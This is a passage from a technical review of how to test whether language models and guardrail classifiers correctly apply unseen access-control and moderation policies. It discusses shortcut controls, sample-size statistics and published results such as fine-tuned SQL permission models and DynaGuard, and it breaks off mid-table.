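Renaming can remove useful information along with the shortcut. When Kumar and colleagues replaced meaningful attribute names with codes such as "A1" in one run, the share of true rules that their language model recovered from an access log fell from 100% to 33%. In a second domain, where the log contained more examples of the rarest rules, the share stayed at 78%. Inferring rules from a log depends more on the meaning of names than applying written rules does, so the effect on a permission-trained model may well be smaller. Still, a drop after renaming doesn't prove that the model had used a shortcut. A tester can distinguish a shortcut from lost information by also swapping ordinary names. Swapping "clinician" and "billing clerk" throughout Policy A keeps the words meaningful but gives billing clerks permission to read diagnoses.

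### What a one-sided control can establish

One-sided controls come from research on language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) describes how classifiers trained on only the second sentence beat chance, even though the correct answer depends on both sentences.

Prompting a model with the policy removed is a weak control, because the model has had no chance to learn the test's regularities. Brown and colleagues recommend training the control on the test set itself. They divide the test into five parts, train on four without the images, score the fifth, and repeat until they have scored every part. On the benchmark VSI-Bench, a text-only model scored 24.7 before this training and 42.7 after it. Before training, the multiple-choice questions in VSI-Bench and another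 benchmark, MMStar, seemed equally hard to answer without the images, with scores of 25.5 and 24.2. Training raised the VSI-Bench score by 13.6 points and the MMStar score by only 5.4.

For an access test, no policy should be split across the five parts. Otherwise the control could learn a policy's answers from other requests under the same policy, and the tester would mistake this for a general shortcut.

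Controls are most useful before the test is final. Han and colleagues tried simple word-based classifiers on their finished test of 300 items, divided into seven groups. Five groups passed. In the group that varied the dialect, a classifier given only the request reached 73.3%, above the group's 41.7% ceiling. That group contained all 15 pairs meant to check that dialect doesn't change the decision, so the researchers drew no conclusions from those pairs.

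A test can still contain shortcuts even if a control that sees only one part of the input scores at chance, because a shortcut may combine a little information from both parts. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) demonstrates this with artificial codes, one in each sentence, that reveal the answer only when combined. In real inference data, adding just the last noun of the first sentence let a model solve 15% of the examples that a control given only the second sentence got wrong.

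One shortcut of this type for the clinic's policy is to permit a request whenever some rule mentions both the role and the column. This gives the right answer for three of the four requests in the earlier table. It fails only on the intern's request for a diagnosis, because the rule that mentions both is a denial. Neither the request alone nor the policy alone would expose the shortcut. A tester can rule it out with pairs of policies that are identical except that one has "may" where the other has "may not".

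A model may not be using a shortcut that a control finds. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) took inference examples that a one-sided control had answered correctly and edited the context so that the right answer changed. Models given the full input still used the context, even though their training data was full of shortcuts. If an access test has a leak, a high score therefore doesn't show whether the model read the policy or used the shortcut, and the tester has to run a better test to find out.

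### Why a few examples leave many rules possible

Even without shortcuts, a few correct decisions are consistent with many policies. The set of policies that agree with all the examples so far is called the version space. Suppose the clinic's policy could assign either yes or no to each of the nine pairs of role and column, which makes 2⁹ = 512 possible policies. The four requests in the earlier table settle four of the nine pairs, leaving 2⁵ = 32 policies in the version space.

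Some examples don't rule out any of the possible rules. Tonni and Shahid (2026), in *What a Memory Preview Cannot Tell You*, studied rules for when an AI assistant may reuse something it remembers, such as the purchase of a desk. Their simpler case has six valid rules, and a user checks a chosen rule by looking at one permitted use and one blocked use. For the rule they examined, 39 such pairs are possible. In 36 of them, all six rules would block the blocked use, so seeing it blocked doesn't help the user tell which rule is in force. On average, a pair leaves 3.2 of the six rules possible.

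An access test has the same weakness if its denials are too obvious. Any sensible clinic would refuse a stranger who asks for every patient's diagnosis, so a correct refusal shows very little about whether the model used Policy A. A request is informative if some plausible policies permit it and others deny it. Tonni and Shahid needed only three well-chosen tests to identify any of the six rules, which is the minimum because two yes-or-no answers can distinguish only four rules.

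In *On the Complexity of Teaching*, Goldman and Kearns (1992) worked out, for many classes of rules, the minimum number of well-chosen examples needed to single out a rule from the others in its class. They call the minimum for the hardest rule to teach the class's teaching dimension. Testers can apply several of their results directly.

A rule might permit access only if the user is a clinician, is on shift and works on the patient's ward. When a rule requires *r* conditions to all hold, *r* + 1 examples are enough to identify it, or four in this case, as long as some available conditions are irrelevant. One example is a permitted request that meets only the required conditions, which shows that nothing else is needed. The others are near misses, denied requests that each fail a single required condition. If rules can also require a condition to be false, the number rises to *r* + 2.

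Exceptions take far more requests to detect. Suppose clinicians may read either all 10,000 records or all but one. To confirm there is no exception, a tester has to try all 10,000, because each request rules out only one possible exception. Random requests will almost certainly miss a rare exception, so the tester should read the policy and write requests that target each exception.

Some systems use an ordered list of rules and apply the first one that matches. Goldman and Kearns show that at most 2*n* − 1 examples are needed to identify such a list over *n* simple conditions. The first *n* examples each meet one condition and show its outcome. The other *n* − 1 each meet several conditions and show which rule comes first. A test of how a model handles conflicts likewise needs requests that match both a permission and a denial.

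All these numbers hold only if the rule belongs to a known, limited class. A language model could be following a much stranger rule, so a test should contain at least such a set of examples, and passing it doesn't show what the model has learned.

### Right answers from the wrong rule

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested how often models reach correct answers through unintended rules. They gave models 480 puzzles in which the solver works out the rule that changes some coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The models also had to state the rule, and the researchers compared it with the one the puzzle's designers intended.

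In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 instead took the rarest colour codes and returned the second smallest. Its rule fitted all the examples and gave the correct answer, although the codes were arbitrary labels. When o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, was given puzzles in text form, about 27% of its correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule. The figure for humans was about 7%, but they saw the puzzles as images, and the researchers could not classify the rules behind about 19% of their correct answers.

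This evidence is indirect, since the models had to discover the rules, whereas a permission-trained model has them in its prompt. But the same thing could easily happen in the clinic. A model can correctly deny an intern's request for a diagnosis under Policy A by applying the explicit denial, or by overlooking that interns inherit clinicians' permissions and concluding that no rule permits the request.

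A tester can ask the model to name the deciding rule and compare its answer with the rule the engine recorded. Stated reasons are useful but not conclusive. Beger and colleagues found that the models' answers matched their stated rules in over 90% of the cases they checked, but not all. The tester can check more directly by removing the explicit denial, which changes the correct decision to "permit". A model that had overlooked the inheritance will still deny.

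### Scoring pairs and unusable answers

Testers can make matched pairs more informative by giving credit only when a model gets both members right. A model that always permits then scores 0%, and one that guesses at random scores 25%. Han and colleagues' 300 items include 30 pairs in which changing one fact changes the correct action. With reasoning switched off, their model got 70.7% of all items right. It got both members right in only 37% or 47% of the pairs, depending on the output format.

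The test also has to distinguish a denial from an answer that the system can't read. Jing and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B for a structured review of each request and blocked the operation if the output was unusable. None of the 80 forbidden requests succeeded, but the model had correctly denied only 22 of them. Formatting failures had blocked the other 58. Only ten of the 80 lawful requests succeeded. When the team forced the output into a valid format, 71 lawful requests succeeded and all the forbidden ones were still blocked.

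### How many independent requests a test contains

A model's errors on requests under the same policy tend to be correlated, because a model that misreads one rule may get every request that depends on it wrong. A thousand requests under a dozen policies therefore provide much less information than a thousand unrelated requests.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect. For *m* requests per policy, it is

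design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike the results under one policy are. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) defines it as the share of the total variance that comes from differences between groups. Dividing the number of requests by the design effect gives the effective sample size, roughly the number of independent requests that would be equally informative.

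With 1,000 requests spread evenly over 12 policies, *m* is about 83.3. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 82.3 × 0.1 = 9.23, and the effective sample size is 1,000/9.23, or about 108. If the requests were independent, a measured accuracy of 90% would have a margin of error of ±1.9 percentage points. The corrected margin is √9.23 times as wide, or ±5.7 points.

Adding more requests under the same policies hardly helps, while adding policies helps a great deal:

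| Policies | Requests per policy | Total requests | Effective sample size (ρ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | about 83 | 1,000 | 108 |
| 12 | about 833 | 10,000 | 119 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 526 |

With 12 policies and this ρ, the effective sample size can never exceed 12/0.1 = 120, however many requests the tester writes.

The true ρ may be much higher. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of industrial maintenance questions generated from rules, measured correlations of about 0.9 among questions from the same rule. With around 45 questions per rule, the design effect was about 40, so the whole benchmark was equivalent to roughly 130 independent questions. After correcting for this, the differences between the closest pairs of top models were no longer statistically significant. At a ρ of 0.9, the 1,000 requests under 12 policies would be equivalent to about 13 independent ones.

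A tester who has the individual results can skip the assumed ρ and compute the standard error directly. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the formula

SE = √( SE₀² + (1/*n*²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_{i,c} − s̄)(s_{j,c} − s̄) )

Here SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, *n* is the number of requests, s_{i,c} is the score on request *i* under policy *c*, and s̄ is the average score. The sum runs over pairs of requests under the same policy. If the scores in a pair tend to be above or below average together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

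The effective sample size also depends on what the tester measures. In one experiment in *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), the same 1,000 rows were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for estimating the median and about 621 for estimating the 95th percentile. False permits and false denials can therefore have different effective sample sizes in the same test.

A test of a training method, rather than of one finished model, should also repeat the training. Han and colleagues trained models three times with targeted examples and three times with random ones. On one measure, the targeted examples beat the random ones by 22.9, 5.9 and 0.8 points, so a single comparison could have suggested either a large benefit or almost none.

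### What zero false permits can show

A model that correctly refuses 300 independent requests that the policy denies could still have a true false-permit rate above zero. If the rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no false permits in 300 requests is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.01, so the test shows with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 1%. In general, the bound is about 3/*n* after *n* correct refusals with no false permits. At a 1% rate, a clinic that receives 10,000 forbidden requests a year would permit about 100 of them. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would require about 3,000 test requests, all correctly refused.

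These figures assume the requests are independent. If the 300 come from 12 policies with 25 requests each and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, the effective sample size is about 88, and the bound rises to about 3.3%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) cautions that using an effective sample size in this kind of calculation is only an approximation and recommends modelling the correlation explicitly.

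A test without errors can't show whether errors cluster by policy, so it is more cautious to count policies instead of requests. If a model gives no false permits on 12 policies with 25 requests each, then at 95% confidence, up to 22% of similar policies could still produce at least one false permit in 25 requests. If the tester instead draws 300 policies independently, tries one forbidden request under each, and again sees no false permits, the upper bound on the false permit rate is 1%. A program can easily generate that many policies, but the bound then applies only to policies like the ones the program writes.

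## Results on policies absent from training

The most direct evidence comes from Klisura and colleagues, who fine-tuned two models on permissions for one collection of databases and tested them on another. They also tested both models without fine-tuning. This baseline is important because an ordinary language model can already follow many written rules, so a decent score on a new policy may not be due to permission training at all.

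### Four roles in every database

The team started from Spider and BIRD, two public collections of databases that come with questions in plain English and the correct SQL for each. Spider supplied 153 databases and about 19,600 requests. BIRD supplied 80 databases, generally larger and more complex, and about 35,800 requests. Every database got the same four roles:

- Role_1 may read everything.
- Role_2 may read some of the tables.
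- Role_3 may read selected columns of every table.
- Role_4 may read only a few non-sensitive tables and some aggregated data.

Each policy is a list of SQL GRANT statements. For example, one statement lets User_3 read employees' names and departments, but User_3 may not read salaries because no statement grants access to them. A program picked the visible tables and columns at random, while making sure that queries could still join tables. A policy engine then checked each request against these permissions to get the correct decision.

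Klisura and colleagues compared three designs:

- **Single-step:** an untrained model reads the database layout, question, user and policy, reasons briefly, and writes either a query or a refusal.
- **Two-step:** one untrained model writes a query without seeing the policy. Another reads the query, user and policy, lists the tables and columns involved, and decides.
- **Fine-tuned:** Mistral-7B or LLaMA 3.1 8B, trained with a LoRA adapter, outputs a query or "Access Denied" with no reasoning.

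The fine-tuning data came only from Spider, and some Spider databases could appear in both training and test. BIRD is the better test of held-out policies because none of its databases were used in training.

### Trained and untrained models on BIRD

The table gives refusal F1 on both collections. Where it shows two scores, the first is for a prompt without worked examples and the second is for a prompt with a few. The last column is the share of forbidden BIRD requests that the system granted, calculated from the published recall.

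| System | Spider F1 | BIRD F1 | False permits on BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, untrained, single-step | .713 / .724 | .633 / .647 | 17% / 17% |
| LLaMA, fine-tuned | .878 | .646 | 25% |
| Mistral, untrained, single-step | .599 / .327 | .552 / .467 | 39% / 56% |
| Mistral, fine-tuned | .933 | .663 | 19% |

On Spider, fine-tuning helped both models a great deal. On BIRD, it made LLaMA less safe, raising the share of forbidden requests the model granted from about a sixth to a quarter. LLaMA's F1 stayed essentially the same only because more of its refusals were correct.

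On BIRD, fine-tuned Mistral scored .11 above its best untrained score, about a third of its gain on Spider. But untrained Mistral was bad at even the parts of the task unrelated to permissions. Its BIRD queries returned the right result less than 10% of the time before fine-tuning and 34% after. Before fine-tuning, it also sometimes wrote "Access Denied" and then wrote a query anyway, so some of the gain in refusals could come from learning to give a clean answer. Fine-tuning brought Mistral roughly to the level of untrained LLaMA.

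Klisura and colleagues describe the fine-tuned models' BIRD scores as competitive. That description is fair for Mistral compared with its own baseline, but LLaMA's F1 did not clearly improve. They report one score for each fine-tuned model, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

### The two-step checker

The untrained two-step systems did much better on BIRD. Without worked examples, F1 was .839 with LLaMA writing the queries and .816 with Mistral. Adding worked examples generally made the two-step systems worse.

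However, neither model checked its own queries in those runs. GPT-4o-mini, a stronger commercial model, did the checking. When the team replaced it, the scores changed sharply:

| Model writing the query | GPT-4o-mini checks | DeepSeek-R1 checks | The same model checks itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | .839 | .840 | .671 |
| Mistral | .816 | .812 | .654 |

The DeepSeek-R1 model used here has 14 billion parameters, about twice as many as the fine-tuned models. The fair comparison is therefore .671 for fine-tuned LLaMA, rather than DeepSeek-R1's .839, and .654 for fine-tuned Mistral. On these comparisons, fine-tuning and self-checking perform about equally well.

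Splitting the task seems to help a capable model. Without worked examples, GPT-4o-mini scored .701 on BIRD in a single step and .852 when it wrote queries and then checked them. For unfamiliar databases, a strong checker that was not fine-tuned would be a better choice than either fine-tuned model.

The checkers were larger than the fine-tuned models and could also reason before deciding. Without that reasoning, GPT-4o-mini's F1 on Spider fell from .877 to .798 in the two-step design and from .832 to .743 in the single-step design. The fine-tuned models had to decide immediately, so a model trained to reason through a policy first might improve on their weak BIRD results.

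### Longer policies

Klisura and colleagues also sorted the BIRD policies by length. Short ones averaged 2,700 characters, medium ones 8,000 and long ones 22,700. The table shows refusal F1, with the share of forbidden requests granted in brackets:

| Policies | GPT-4o-mini, single-step | GPT-4o-mini, two-step | Mistral, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | .809 (8%) | .904 (5%) | .769 (10%) |
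| Medium | .711 (12%) | .787 (6%) | .660 (19%) |
| Long | .630 (31%) | .690 (3%) | .548 (53%) |

All three got worse, but in different ways. On long policies, the two-step system granted very few forbidden requests but refused far too many legitimate ones. Fine-tuned Mistral granted more than half of the forbidden requests. Its published F1 on long policies may be too high, since the published precision (.450) and recall (.475) give an F1 of .46.

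Truncated input is a plausible explanation for Mistral's collapse. The fine-tuning setup cut inputs off at 4,096 tokens (the word fragments a model reads), and a policy of 22,700 characters probably takes more than 5,000, even without the database layout. If the same limit applied during testing, the input was missing some of the rules and possibly the question, which came after the policy. The collapse would then be weak evidence about whether the model can generalize to new policies.

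The length results also help interpret the main scores, which are hard to judge because Klisura and colleagues don't state what share of the BIRD test requests were denials. If half were, a model that refused everything would score .667, higher than either fine-tuned model.

The share of forbidden requests in the test set was probably lower, at about 28%. Alongside F1, the team published a "leakage" rate, defined as the share of queries wrongly permitted, and gave 33% for the two-step system on long policies. That can't be right if recall was .974, because the system then granted only 2.6% of forbidden requests. The figure does make sense as the share of legitimate requests refused. For every 100 forbidden requests, the system refused about 97, and at a precision of .534 it must also have refused about 85 legitimate ones. If those 85 were 33% of the legitimate requests, there were about 258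 legitimate requests, and forbidden ones made up 28% of the total. The same calculation gives 27% or 28% for both GPT-4o-mini systems at every policy length.

If the main BIRD test had that mix, refusing everything would score only about .43, so the fine-tuned models were doing something useful. But both would have been right only slightly more often than a model that permitted everything, about 77% of the time compared with about 72%.

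### What changed between Spider and BIRD

Fine-tuned LLaMA's F1 fell by .23 from Spider to BIRD, and Mistral's by .27. These drops don't isolate the effect of new policies, because several other things changed at the same time.

BIRD is harder for all the models. The four untrained single-step models, prompted without worked examples, scored .05 to .10 lower on it, so its difficulty explains well under half of the fine-tuned models' drop.

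Length accounts for some of it. But even on short BIRD policies, fine-tuned Mistral scored .769, which is .16 below its Spider score.

The databases were new as well. To decide whether a clinic employee may see "what each patient owes", a model first has to work out that the answer is in the balance column. Klisura and colleagues found that models given many similar columns sometimes invented one, such as "user_revenue" in place of "customer_income". Because the invented name didn't match the policy, the model wrongly permitted the request. A model could make this mistake even if it understood the permissions perfectly. A tester could remove the problem by supplying the correct query and asking only whether the policy allows it.

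The policies may be the least novel part of the test, because the same program generated them for both Spider and BIRD, with the same four roles in the same order. Role_1 always has full access, so a model that learns to permit all of Role_1's requests will be right about them every time in both collections, without using the GRANT statements. If the roles made equal numbers of requests, this shortcut would correctly decide a quarter of them. A model could also learn, again without the GRANT statements, to lean toward denying Role_4's requests.

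Klisura and colleagues report no control that gives a model only the role name, and no test with the names shuffled. Shu and Lin's control got every answer right from the role alone, but it used pairs selected from these permissions, so it doesn't show how accurate this shortcut would be on the full data. Because the shortcut works equally well on both collections, it can't explain the drop, but it could mean that .646 and .663 overstate how well the models read unfamiliar policies.

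A tester could separate these causes by writing new permissions for the Spider databases using a different recipe, with shuffled role names and policies of the usual length. If the fine-tuned models still scored around .9, new databases and long inputs would be the main problem on BIRD. If their scores fell to the level of models without fine-tuning, the fine-tuned models had mostly learned the original recipe.

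### Moderation models that read rules at run time

Researchers have studied held-out rules more in content moderation, where a "guardrail" model checks whether a conversation or an agent's actions break a policy. This evidence is indirect, but it comes from much larger and more varied sets of rules. The F1 scores below are out of 100, with "violation" as the class to detect.

Earlier guardrails mostly used fixed categories of harm. Controllable safety alignment (CoSA, 2025) let users write their own requirements in "safety configs", but only for safety. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) trained guardrails on a wide range of business rules, including rules about discounts, returns and when to pass a customer to the sales team.

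Researchers wrote about 500 rules by hand, expanded them to 5,000 with the help of language models, and combined these into 40,000 policies to train a guardrail model. GPT-4o judged each training conversation against one rule at a time, which is easier than judging it against a whole policy. The guardrail had to learn to detect whether the conversation broke any rule in the policy. The test, DynaBench, contains 543 examples built by hand and uses no individual rule from the training set.

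The most useful results come from several versions of one model, Qwen3-4B:

| Training | DynaBench (new rules) | WildGuard (harmful content) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 41.0 |
| Harmful-content data only | 33.3 | 79.6 |
| Varied policies only | 75.4 | 68.0 |

Both trained versions had 40,000 examples of supervised fine-tuning and 11,000 of reinforcement learning. Hoover and colleagues had also rewritten the harmful-content data as policies, such as "Do not print harmful content". Practice with the task format is therefore unlikely to explain the increase to 75.4. Training on a narrow set of policies barely helped with new rules, but training on many different policies did help. The varied training also helped with harmful content, which the team had deliberately left out of the varied policies.

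The gain depends on the starting model. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B already scored 60.7 on DynaBench, and training on a mixture of both kinds of data raised its score to 73.1. The smaller model gained far more, so testing it alone would have made the training look much more effective.

The trained 8B model still got 60.7% of the examples with multi-clause rules wrong, and 53.4% of those that required counting. It made no errors on examples chosen for their long context. Access policies are full of conditions and exceptions, so the errors on multi-clause rules suggest that the model may do poorly on access policies too.

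### Web agents and held-out domains

*Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2026) introduces PolicyGuardBench, which pairs records of a web agent's actions with rules such as "Do not click 'Delete' without a prior confirmation step". It has about 60,000 pairs, drawn from 733 action records and 2,195 rules. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the training pairs raised its F1 from 53.5 to 87.6.

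The team split the data by action record, so the same rule could appear in both training and test, and that result doesn't measure performance on new policies. The untrained model's score is also a weak baseline. Violations make up 42.4% of the benchmark, so a model that flagged every action as a violation would score about 60.

In a second, more relevant experiment, Wen and colleagues trained on four of the benchmark's five domains, which include shopping, maps and the coding site GitLab, and tested on the fifth, repeating this for each domain. Average accuracy was 93.3% on the training domains and 90.8% on the held-out ones. They argue that accuracy would have dropped much further if the model had relied on quirks of particular domains.

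The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't account for quirks that all five domains share. GPT-4o wrote the candidate rules for all of them, and another language model did most of the labelling. To balance the data, the team also paired action records with randomly chosen rules that the actions did not break. A model could get many of these pairs right by noticing that the rule is unrelated to what the agent did, and that shortcut would work as well in a new domain. The team also doesn't report scores without the training for these splits, so it is unknown how much the training added.

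### A model trained without policies

A model can improve on a policy benchmark without being trained on policies. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a small guardrail model for harmful content, to give the same verdict on a case regardless of its format. They used 1,000 safety cases, which they rewrote in several formats, including conversations and records of agents using tools. The new training data contained no policies of the kind the benchmarks use.

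The resulting model, UniGuard, improved enormously on both benchmarks. Pham and colleagues also ran the two policy-trained guardrails on each other's home test:

| Model | Task-specific policies in training | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B | None | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| UniGuard-0.6B | None | 64.8 | 74.9 |
| DynaGuard-4B | For conversations | 59.3 | 75.5 |
| PolicyGuard-4B | For web agents | 87.6 | 72.0 |

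UniGuard almost matched DynaGuard-4B on DynaBench, although DynaGuard had trained on tens of thousands of policies and is more than six times as large. This makes it harder to attribute a high DynaBench score to policy training. UniGuard may have inherited some ability to interpret rules from its starting model, or it may recognize bad behaviour by an assistant without relying much on the rules. Testing it with the policies removed would help distinguish these explanations.

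On PolicyGuardBench, the rise from 4.3 to 64.8 is less impressive than it looks, because the original guardrail hardly ever caught a violation and UniGuard scored only about five points above what a model would get by flagging everything. When the team added policy data based on PolicyGuardBench's own training set, the score rose to 70.3, but the DynaBench score hardly changed.

After training on a huge variety of policies for conversations, DynaGuard did no better on web agents' actions than a model that flags everything. The variety of policies evidently didn't prepare it to judge actions. Transfer from agents' actions to conversations went better, with PolicyGuard scoring 72.0 on DynaBench. But Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B, a guardrail of the same size without such training, scored 70.4.

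Pham and colleagues present their result as evidence that a model can handle new formats, but they do not claim that the model is robust to entirely new policies.

### OpenAI's policy-reading models

In October 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models that read a policy, reason about it and label content accordingly. The *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes them as OpenAI's general gpt-oss models, further trained for this task. In an internal test, OpenAI gave the models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it labeled the content correctly under every one. The trained models beat the original gpt-oss models, which are the right baseline for judging the training.

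They also narrowly beat GPT-5. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* gives the scores as 46.3% for the larger model and 43.2% for GPT-5. A score of 46.3% is less alarming than it sounds because one wrong label makes the whole answer wrong. For example, with five policies and independent errors, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would score about 47%. The result supports training a model to reason from a written policy, but it would be better evidence of generalization if OpenAI had said how much the test policies differed from the training policies.

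Image moderation researchers have started to distinguish explicitly between policies seen in training and new ones. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) defines a test that trains a model under one policy and evaluates it under others with different categories. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) separates familiar policy families from held-out definitions.

### How moderation differs from authorization

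The moderation results show that fine-tuning can make a model better at applying written rules it has never seen, at least when the training rules are varied and the new inputs resemble those in training. Access policies require different things of a model than moderation rules do.

Most moderation rules describe content. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 1,000 rules from over 150 policy documents in areas such as finance, education and social media. They mainly restrict what people may post, request or do, and they usually apply to everyone. In authorization, a request can be forbidden even when its content is harmless. Under Policy A, a billing clerk may ask for a patient's balance but a clinician may not, so the wording of the request isn't enough to determine whether it is allowed.

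General knowledge also helps more with content moderation than with access permissions. A model that has never seen a rule against insulting customers can still guess which messages break it, but it can't guess which of four tables Role_2 may read, because a program chose them at random.

A few moderation rules come close to access control. In one DynaBench example, a gym's assistant must not reveal a member's appointment times to other users. A user asks for a slot before noon if a certain member has a session on 14 August, and after noon otherwise. The slot the assistant offers reveals whether the member has a session that day. A guardrail that catches this can recognize an indirect disclosure, which it could not learn from a list of permitted columns. But it only has to apply one prohibition, without looking up roles or combining inherited permissions.

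Policy A also has a different default from DynaBench and PolicyGuardBench. In those benchmarks, behaviour that no rule mentions is acceptable, so a guardrail can pass anything its rules don't cover. Under Policy A, the default is to refuse, so a clinician can't read a balance because no rule mentions it. A model that applied the moderation default to Policy A would show the clinician the balance.

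## Changing the policy while the request stays the same

When Klisura and colleagues moved their models from Spider to BIRD, the databases, questions and policies all changed at once, so nobody can tell which change caused the errors. A policy edit test changes only the policy. The tester gives the model a request with one policy, then repeats the request word for word with an edited policy that reverses the correct decision.

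When a policy change also changes the correct answer to a request, a model that only recognizes familiar requests will get one of the two cases wrong, because it gives the same answer under both policies. To get both right, a model has to base its answer on the policy.

Some models change their answers whenever the prompt looks different, so a changed answer alone doesn't show that the model applied the new policy. The tester also needs edits that shouldn't change the decision.

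### Four edits

Here are four ways to edit the clinic's Policy A:

| Edit | Example | Request | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the deciding rule | Delete "Interns may not read diagnoses" | An intern reads a diagnosis | Changes from deny to permit |
| Reverse a rule | "Billing clerks may read names and balances" becomes "Billing clerks may not read names or balances" | A billing clerk reads a balance | Changes from permit to deny |
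| Reorder the rules | Move the interns' denial to the top | An intern reads a diagnosis | Stays deny |
| Change an irrelevant rule | Let billing clerks read only names | An intern reads a diagnosis | Stays deny |

Removing a rule changes the decision only if nothing else in the policy leads to the same result. If Policy A also barred all trainees from medical details, deleting the rule that denies interns access would not change the decision.

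Deleting a rule also deletes its words, so a model might react to the missing words without understanding the rule. Reversing a rule is a stricter test because switching between "may" and "may not" leaves nearly all the other words in place.

Whether rule order matters depends on how the system resolves conflicts. Order doesn't matter under Policy A, because denials override permissions regardless of their position. In a system that applies the first matching rule, moving a rule can reverse a decision, so the tester should rerun the policy engine after every edit.

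### Removing the violated rule

The most informative published tests of policy edits come from content moderation, so they are indirect evidence about access control. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested Qwen3-4B, with and without reasoning, and DynaGuard-8B, which Hoover and colleagues had trained to apply policies. For each conversation that violated a policy, Li and colleagues removed every rule it broke and kept the rest, which changed the correct verdict from "unsafe" to "safe".

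Qwen3-4B changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, Qwen3-4B with reasoning in 82%, and DynaGuard-8B in only 36%. Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on policies weakened an ability that ordinary instruction-following models keep. Their numbers don't establish this, but if they are right, training a model to apply policies could make it worse at noticing when a policy changes.

The main problem is that Qwen3-4B rarely finds violations without reasoning. With the full policy, its F1 was 26.9%, compared with 55.1% when it used reasoning and 56.6% for DynaGuard-8B. A model that answers "safe" by default will be correct once the violated rule is removed, whether or not it used the policy. So it matters whether the 64% includes violations that Qwen3-4B had missed.

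Li and colleagues say that they computed the rate on the unsafe examples, which leaves this open. Their other results help narrow it down. The three F1 scores match those for an altered version of DynaBench, for which they also report accuracy. Let *e* be the share of wrong verdicts and *t* the share of all examples that the model correctly flagged as violations. Then

F1 = 2*t* / (2*t* + *e*), so *t* = *e* × F1 / (2 × (1 − F1))

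Qwen3-4B was 63.05% accurate, so *e* is 0.3695 and *t* is about 0.068. The model correctly flagged about 7 in 100 examples. A smaller DynaGuard model correctly flagged 23 in 100, so at least 23 in 100 were violations, and Qwen3-4B caught at most 30% of them.

Li and colleagues most likely counted only the violations that each model had first caught. The 64% can't be the share of all violations for which Qwen3-4B changed its verdict, because it could only change its verdict on those it had flagged, which were at most 30% of the total. The 64% also doesn't fit the share of all violations labelled "safe" after the removal, since the model had already labelled at least 70% of them "safe" beforehand.

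In that case, the three percentages cover different sets of examples. Multiplying each by the number of violations the model caught gives the number it got right both before and after the edit:

| Model | Violations caught, per 100 examples | Changed to "safe" | Right both times, per 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7 | 64% | 4 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 21 | 82% | 18 |
| DynaGuard-8B | 18 | 36% | 7 |

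By this estimate, DynaGuard-8B did somewhat better than Qwen3-4B without reasoning, and both did far worse than Qwen3-4B with reasoning. DynaGuard-8B still has a serious weakness, because after the relevant rule was gone, it kept flagging nearly two thirds of the violations it had caught before. But that doesn't show that it handled missing rules better before training.

Showing erosion requires comparing the same model before and after training. DynaGuard-8B started from Qwen3-8B, which Li and colleagues didn't include in these tests. Their closest comparison is between Qwen3-4B and DynaGuard-4B on the altered DynaBench. DynaGuard-4B was slightly less accurate, at 59.5% against 63.1%. It caught more than three times as many violations but raised more false alarms, which could reflect a greater tendency to answer "unsafe" as much as any change in how well it reads policies.

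### Why the verdict might stay "unsafe"

Li and colleagues removed every rule that an example was labelled as breaking, but another rule might still forbid the same conversation. DynaBench policies contain about 14 rules on average and as many as 91. Hoover and colleagues planned how each test conversation would break or follow its original policy, and human reviewers agreed with the labels on 96% of a sample of 25. Li and colleagues don't report a similar check for the shortened policies.

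If a remaining rule did forbid the conversation, DynaGuard-8B was right to keep flagging it. Such cases probably don't account for most of its apparent errors, because Qwen3-4B with reasoning changed to "safe" in 82% of its own cases. They could account for some, particularly if Qwen3-4B missed violations that DynaGuard-8B detected.

Li and colleagues suggest that models fail this test because they judge the content without relying on the supplied rules. But when the researchers removed the entire policy, F1 fell below 6% for all three models, which mostly answered "safe". A model that had simply learned to flag certain content should have kept flagging it. DynaGuard-8B may instead have applied a similar rule too broadly, or become suspicious whenever the prompt contained any list of rules. Removing the policy creates an unusual input, though, so this result isn't decisive.

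A useful control, which Li and colleagues don't report, would be to delete a rule that the conversation did not break. If DynaGuard-8B still answered "unsafe", and changed its answer only when the tester deleted the rule that was broken, that would be good evidence that it used the rule. The control would also show how many verdicts change merely because the prompt is different.

### Reordering the rules

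For the reordering test, Li and colleagues used GuardSet-X, a moderation benchmark whose individual rules they had combined into lists. They compared the original order with reversed and random orders. They also tested GuardReasoner-3B, a safety model trained to reason before answering:

| Model | Accuracy, original order | Average accuracy, reordered | Examples with consistent verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
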